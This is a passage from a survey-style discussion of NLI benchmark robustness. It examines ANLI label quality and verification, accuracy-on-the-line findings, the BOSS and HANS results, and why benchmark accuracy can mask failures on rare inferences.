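The share of items about numbers halves between rounds 1 and 3. One reason may be that RoBERTa had learned from the earlier items and was harder to fool with numbers. Another may be that many round 3 premises come from sources other than Wikipedia, whose articles often begin with dates. Either way, a model's average over the three rounds combines quite different tests.

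More than half of ANLI's items depend partly on outside knowledge or plausibility, so the test covers much more than whether a model can combine a context with a word pair, and you can't tell from a low score which skill a model lacks. Williams and colleagues found that the RoBERTa model from round 3 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.52 on items about numbers and 0.41 on items that require working out what a word or phrase refers to.

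Their comparison of architectures needs checking, however. They list XLNet and BART among the weakest models, with answers that barely agree with RoBERTa's, but XLNet beat RoBERTa on two rounds in Nie and colleagues' results. A mistake in the label order might explain the discrepancy.

Some labels are also out of date. One round 2 premise describes the 2004 film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the label is entailment. That was correct in 2019, when the writer submitted it. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that knows the date should answer "contradiction" and would be marked wrong.

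### Label errors and disagreement

The linguist disagreed with the label on 3.3% of items in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. Another 3% or so seemed to have more than one reasonable label. If these judgements are right, a perfect reader would score between 94% and 98%.

The verifiers disagreed far more often. Nie and colleagues report that the verifiers agreed with the writer 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time in the three rounds. An item could reach the development or test set only if at least one of the first two verifiers agreed with the writer. So if these figures cover the first two verifiers, one of them rejected the writer's label on 2 × (100 − 86.1), or 28%, of the items in round 1. The same calculation gives 31% in round 2 and 32% in round 3. The reported kappa statistics for the writers and the first two verifiers imply the same shares.

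Many of these rejections were probably slips, since the linguist disputed so few labels. But the linguist could see the labels and may have accepted some that other careful readers would not have chosen. Agreement was similar for SNLI (85.8%) and MNLI (85.2%), but ANLI's figures leave out the items that failed verification. In rounds 2 and 3, about half of the items on which the model disagreed with the writer failed.

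Verification catches plain mistakes much better than it catches contested labels. Let p be the share of readers who would choose the writer's label. The item survives if the first two verifiers both choose it, or if one of them does and the third agrees, so the probability is

p² + 2p(1 − p)p = p²(3 − 2p).

An item passes verification less than 1% of the time if 5% of readers would choose the writer's label, but 35% of the time if 40% would, even though most readers would still reject that label. When the model gives the answer that most readers prefer on such an item, the procedure counts it as a model error and sends the item to the verifiers. Adversarial collection can therefore concentrate contested items in the test set.

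Phang and colleagues found such a concentration when they filtered MNLI. Annotators agreed on 88.5% of the labels in the full development set, but only 73.2% in the version filtered with the strongest model. The items left after filtering may be hard, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Bowman and Dahl distinguish careless labels and unclear instructions from legitimate disagreement. For example, people can reasonably disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich" because they define "sandwich" differently. Bowman and Dahl suggest either removing such items or asking models to predict how people's votes divide. The second option would require new annotation for ANLI, which has too few votes per item to estimate that division.

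### Scores of current models

In 2020, GPT-3 scored barely above chance on ANLI when given only a few examples, and Kiela and colleagues took this as evidence that models were far from human performance. Newer models do much better. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models in 2026, and the models' average accuracy over the three rounds ranged from 51.4% for OLMo 3 7B to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with Qwen3.8-27B at 75.2%. Nie and colleagues reported an average of 55.7% over the same rounds for RoBERTa fine-tuned on all of ANLI. The best two of the eight language models score 6 to 11 points below the rate at which individual verifiers agreed with the writers. The 2026 study left out several of that year's strongest models, which may score higher.

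Among these eight models, MNLI accuracy barely predicts ANLI accuracy (rank correlation +0.05). The two OLMo models differ by half a point on MNLI and by ten points on ANLI. Grok is seventh on MNLI but first on ANLI. Excluding Grok, the only model that reasoned before answering, raises the correlation to +0.36, but seven models are too few to distinguish that from zero.

The relation may be weak because MNLI's labels partly reflect conventions, such as how likely something must be to count as entailed. Fine-tuning teaches these conventions, but a prompted model may not have learned them and could score lower on MNLI even if it reasons well.

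ANLI's writers targeted none of the eight models, so comparing these models on ANLI is fairer than comparing RoBERTa with XLNet. The best of the eight score 75% to 78%, and if the linguist's estimate is right, many of their errors are not due to bad labels. As scores approach 90%, contested and outdated labels will account for a growing share of the remaining errors, and small differences between models won't mean much until someone relabels the items.

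## Evidence that higher accuracy does go with robustness

People chose the items in ANLI and in the tests with controlled changes because they expected models to fail on them. Other researchers have tested models on data that simply come from a different source than the training data, such as letters instead of telephone calls. Models that are more accurate on data from the training source usually do better on such data too.

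### A straight line in image classification

The clearest evidence comes from image classification. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on familiar images. In many cases, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on a new collection gathered in nearly the same way. For 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years, it explained 98.4%.

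Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that the distance from 90% to 95% is about the same as from 50% to 64%. Without this stretching, the trend in the points would have to curve as it approached 100%.

The models lose accuracy on most of the shifted sets, but their accuracy on the original test set predicts how much. Changing a model's size, the number of training images or the length of training usually moves it along the same line relating the two accuracies.

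*Effective robustness* measures how far a model lies above such a line. As *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines it,

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts.

A model can be robust for its accuracy and still be a poor choice. Suppose the line predicts 80% accuracy on shifted data for a model with 90% on familiar data, and 73% for a model with 84%. A training method that changes a model's scores from 90% and 80% to 84% and 77% raises its effective robustness from zero to four points, although the model does worse on both kinds of data.

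The linear relation is weak or absent under some shifts. When Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital. When they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, a linear fit explained only 44% of the variance, but this rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

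Miller and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with linear classifiers, the models' accuracies before and after a shift fall on a line if the direction of the shift is independent of the models. The relation can be far from a line if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. ANLI's writers were adversaries of this kind, so there is little reason to expect ANLI scores to follow a line.

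### New genres of text

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with MNLI. They fine-tuned four models only on MNLI's telephone conversations, then tested them on two other genres.

| Model | Telephone (familiar) | Letters | Face-to-face conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 77.5% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| BERT-base | 81.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
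| BERT-large | 84.0% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.4% |

The models rank in the same order on all three genres, and no model loses more than two points. Accuracy on the old genre is a good guide to how well an NLI model will do on a new genre of ordinary English.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless reject the explanation that pre-trained models are more robust simply because they are more accurate. They measure robustness by the drop in accuracy, and larger models did not have smaller drops. In a test on film reviews, for example, BERT-base fell from 91.9% to 87.5% and BERT-large from 93.6% to 88.3%. BERT-large lost more but was still more accurate on the new reviews. So accuracy on the original data can predict accuracy on shifted data without predicting the size of the drop.

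Pre-training reduced the drop in several of their tests. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, an older recurrent network lost over 35 points when the source of the sentences changed, while RoBERTa lost nothing. This advantage may not extend to noisy data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found the pre-trained ones less robust than the older ones when part of the data was noisy.

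### BOSS and the V-shaped relation

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to test harder shifts than a change from telephone calls to letters. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, they built BOSS, a collection of 20 datasets for five language tasks. For NLI, the in-distribution dataset is MNLI, and the shifted ones are ANLI (with its three rounds merged), ContractNLI (whose premises are legal contracts) and WANLI (a synthetic dataset based on MNLI).

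Yuan and colleagues varied model size, the number of training items, the number of trainable weights and the length of training to get models with a wide range of MNLI scores. They then plotted accuracy on each shifted dataset against accuracy on MNLI. In sentiment analysis and named entity recognition, shifted accuracy rose linearly, as in image classification. In question answering, it rose slowly at first and then faster.

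All three NLI plots were V-shaped, with accuracy on the shifted dataset falling and then rising as MNLI accuracy increased. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability learn a "distractor task", such as detecting word overlap, which helps on MNLI but hurts elsewhere, and that stronger models learn to ignore it. If so, a higher MNLI score predicts worse accuracy on shifted data among weak models but better accuracy among strong ones.

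The V for ANLI is shallow, since the plotted scores run only from about 28% to 38%, and guessing gets 33%. It may also arise partly because people wrote the items to fool BERT and RoBERTa models. An untrained model guesses, a better one may repeat those models' mistakes, and an even better one avoids some of them. Yuan and colleagues also removed outlying points by hand to make the fitted lines clearer, which makes the relation look neater than it was.

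Individual models' scores are easier to interpret. The first two models in the table are versions of T5, Google's text-to-text model, fine-tuned on MNLI. The other two are OpenAI models that received only a written instruction.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 89.4% | 36.2% | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| T5-3B | 90.6% | 46.0% | 44.6% | 65.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 69.7% | 48.4% | 37.4% | 52.2% |
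| gpt-3.5-turbo | 68.8% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 49.0% |

T5-3B beats T5-large by only 1.2 points on MNLI but by almost ten on ANLI, and the ANLI difference is about eight times its standard error. Yuan and colleagues also tried five methods meant to make T5-large more robust, but the best raised its ANLI score by only 0.3 points. However, T5-3B is several times larger than T5-large, so its size may matter more than its slightly higher MNLI score.

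The ContractNLI scores are weaker evidence. Two models that Yuan and colleagues had not fine-tuned scored exactly 46.29%, probably because they gave the same answer to every item. If so, both fine-tuned T5 models do worse than a constant answer. The contracts also average about 1,700 words, compared with 19 for MNLI's premises, so a low score may have little to do with inference.

The relation does not hold across fine-tuned and prompted models. The two OpenAI models, which were not fine-tuned to MNLI's conventions and shortcuts, score about 20 points below T5-large on MNLI but more than ten points above it on ANLI. Yuan and colleagues warn that the OpenAI models' pre-training data may also have included some of the test data.

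Yuan and colleagues' choice of datasets also affects the result. They trained a T5 model on MNLI, tested it on seven candidate datasets, and dropped BioNLI and DocNLI partly because it did well on them (77.6% and 75.7%). They also dropped SNLI, where it scored 87.3%, for being too similar to MNLI, yet kept WANLI, which is more similar by their own measure. BOSS therefore consists of difficult shifts, and its NLI results provide little evidence about mild ones.

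### Larger and better pre-trained models on HANS

HANS tests whether models rely on known shortcuts, so a link between HANS and MNLI accuracy is stronger evidence that accuracy goes with robustness than a link under natural shifts would be. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on MNLI, with five runs of each. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, tested ten models, using both a standard training program and one of their own. Each cell gives MNLI accuracy and then HANS accuracy, as percentages separated by a slash.

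| Model | Tu and colleagues | Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | Bhargava and colleagues, own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Not tested | 64.5 / 50.0 | 67.4 / 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | Not tested | 72.3 / 51.0 | 76.3 / 52.3 |
| BERT-small | Not tested | 76.5 / 50.4 | 78.4 / 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | Not tested | 79.6 / 51.0 | 80.0 / 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 / 62.5 | 83.7 / 54.0 | 84.0 / 69.0 |
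| ALBERT-base | Not tested | 83.1 / 66.6 | 84.2 / 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | Not tested | 85.1 / 70.6 | 85.5 / 70.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 / 71.4 | 85.9 / 72.0 | 86.5 / 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 / 74.1 | 87.5 / 73.1 | 87.5 / 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 / 77.1 | 90.3 / 80.0 | 90.0 / 82.1 |

The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy is +0.98 with the standard program and +0.95 with the other program. The four models that Tu and colleagues tested rank in the same order on both tests. MNLI accuracy is thus a good predictor of which of these models will do better on HANS, even though it could not predict which of a hundred copies of BERT-base with almost equal MNLI scores would do better.

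The relation between MNLI and HANS accuracy is nonlinear. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rises by 15 points while HANS accuracy stays at chance. Above about 83% on MNLI, each extra point goes with several points on HANS. Parameter count alone doesn't explain this, because ALBERT-base, which reuses its weights across layers, has fewer parameters than BERT-small and does far better on HANS.

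The two columns for Bhargava and colleagues differ most for BERT-base, which scores about 84% on MNLI with either program but 54% on HANS with one and 69% with the other. Part of the difference may come from the length of training. Tu and colleagues found that BERT-base's MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes over the data, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have produced a less robust model.

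Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to rare training items. By their count, MNLI has 727 items in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment. They removed non-entailments from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random items had no such effect. Pre-training therefore seems to help models learn from a few exceptions, but not to make up for exceptions that are missing.

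In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) also found that larger models rely less on word overlap, and concluded that the difference arises in pre-training. But the benefit varies with the challenge set. Tu and colleagues trained the same models to recognise paraphrases and tested them on PAWS, where the two sentences share nearly all their words but can differ in meaning. Going from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base raised accuracy by 6.5 points, from 36.1% to 42.6%, compared with almost 12 points on HANS.

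A model with a better HANS score may be only as robust as its accuracy predicts. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested this by fine-tuning models on varying amounts of MNLI or SNLI and comparing them at equal accuracy. They averaged the results over other NLI datasets, including HANS and a set of medical items. Across five sizes of BERT, larger models were more robust only to the extent that they were more accurate. RoBERTa models pre-trained on more text were more robust even at the same accuracy.

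### Newer and larger models

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using training and test sets from earlier publications. For 14 pairs of datasets, at least one model scored over 90% accuracy on familiar data and lost no more than three points on the shifted data. They think further research on those pairs is unlikely to teach much about robustness.

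On challenge sets, by contrast, scores varied widely. Among NLI models with at least 85% accuracy on familiar data, the best scores were 97.9% on the one-word replacements by Glockner and colleagues, but only 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on the three rounds of ANLI. On HANS, the best scores were 98.9% for lexical overlap, 70.3% for subsequences and 71.2% for constituents. Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake, since those three scores average 80.1%.

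The same contrast appeared in tests with small controlled edits. All 19 models were more than 89% accurate at deciding whether two questions were duplicates, but one scored as low as 51% on CheckList tests for that task. Larger models generally did better, though accuracy on individual CheckList tests sometimes fell by ten points from one size to the next.

Among the language models that Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025, each larger OPT model scored higher on both MNLI and HANS, and the three OLMo2 models ranked in the same order on MNLI, HANS and ANLI. But the largest OPT model scored 53.0% on ANLI and the largest OLMo2 model scored 68.3%, although they were less than two points apart on MNLI. The training sets were tiny, so small differences are uncertain, but a 15-point gap on ANLI is hard to dismiss. MNLI accuracy seems to predict robustness better within a family of models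 than between families, which is consistent with the finding that it did not predict ANLI scores among the varied prompted models of 2026.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports a more extreme case outside NLI. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B both scored 100% on familiar artificial tasks, but 8.52% and 0.01% when the test combined known steps in new ways.

### Why both findings can be true

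A shifted dataset still tests several abilities at once. A letter and a telephone call both require a model to recognise synonyms, resolve pronouns and use common knowledge, so a model that is better at these will do better on both. A controlled change isolates one ability, and that ability may hardly affect the benchmark score.

Suppose that 2% of a benchmark's items depend on a downward context. If a model gets a share d of these right and a share u of the others, its accuracy is

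0.98u + 0.02d.

Getting every downward item wrong instead of right lowers benchmark accuracy by at most two points. A model with u = 92% and d = 0 scores 90.2%, while one with u = 90% and d = 95% scores 90.1%, so the benchmark can't distinguish a model that gets every downward item wrong from one that gets nearly all of them right.

Suppose three models are tested on a shifted dataset. As in the original dataset, 2% of the items are downward, but each model's accuracy on the other items is ten percentage points lower. The controlled test contains only downward items.

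| Model | u | d | Benchmark | Shifted dataset | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 80.2% | 70.4% | 90% |
| B | 85% | 50% | 84.3% | 74.5% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 0% | 88.2% | 78.4% | 0% |

In this example, benchmark accuracy perfectly predicts accuracy on the shifted dataset, yet the model that scores best on both fails every item of the controlled test. The reversed order is made up, and d could just as well rise with u. The arithmetic only shows that the benchmark barely constrains d.

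In real models, higher accuracy on familiar data can also go with lower accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that this can happen when noisy data is combined with irrelevant features, and that shortcut features can contribute. McCoy and colleagues had already warned that neural networks tend to adopt rules that work in frequent cases and fail in rare ones.

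Downward inferences make up much less than 2% of MNLI. Yanaka and colleagues found about one in every 5,000 training items. At that rate, a test set of 9,815 items would contain about two, and getting both wrong would lower accuracy by 0.02 points, far less than the difference between two training runs.

This scarcity may also explain why larger models improve on HANS but still fail on negation. MNLI has several hundred exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut, and Tu and colleagues found that pre-trained models can learn from them. MNLI has far fewer downward inferences, and RoBERTa-large trained on it failed on nearly all the downward inferences in MoNLI. Fine-tuning models of several sizes on MNLI, with a few more downward inferences added each time, would show how many each size needs.
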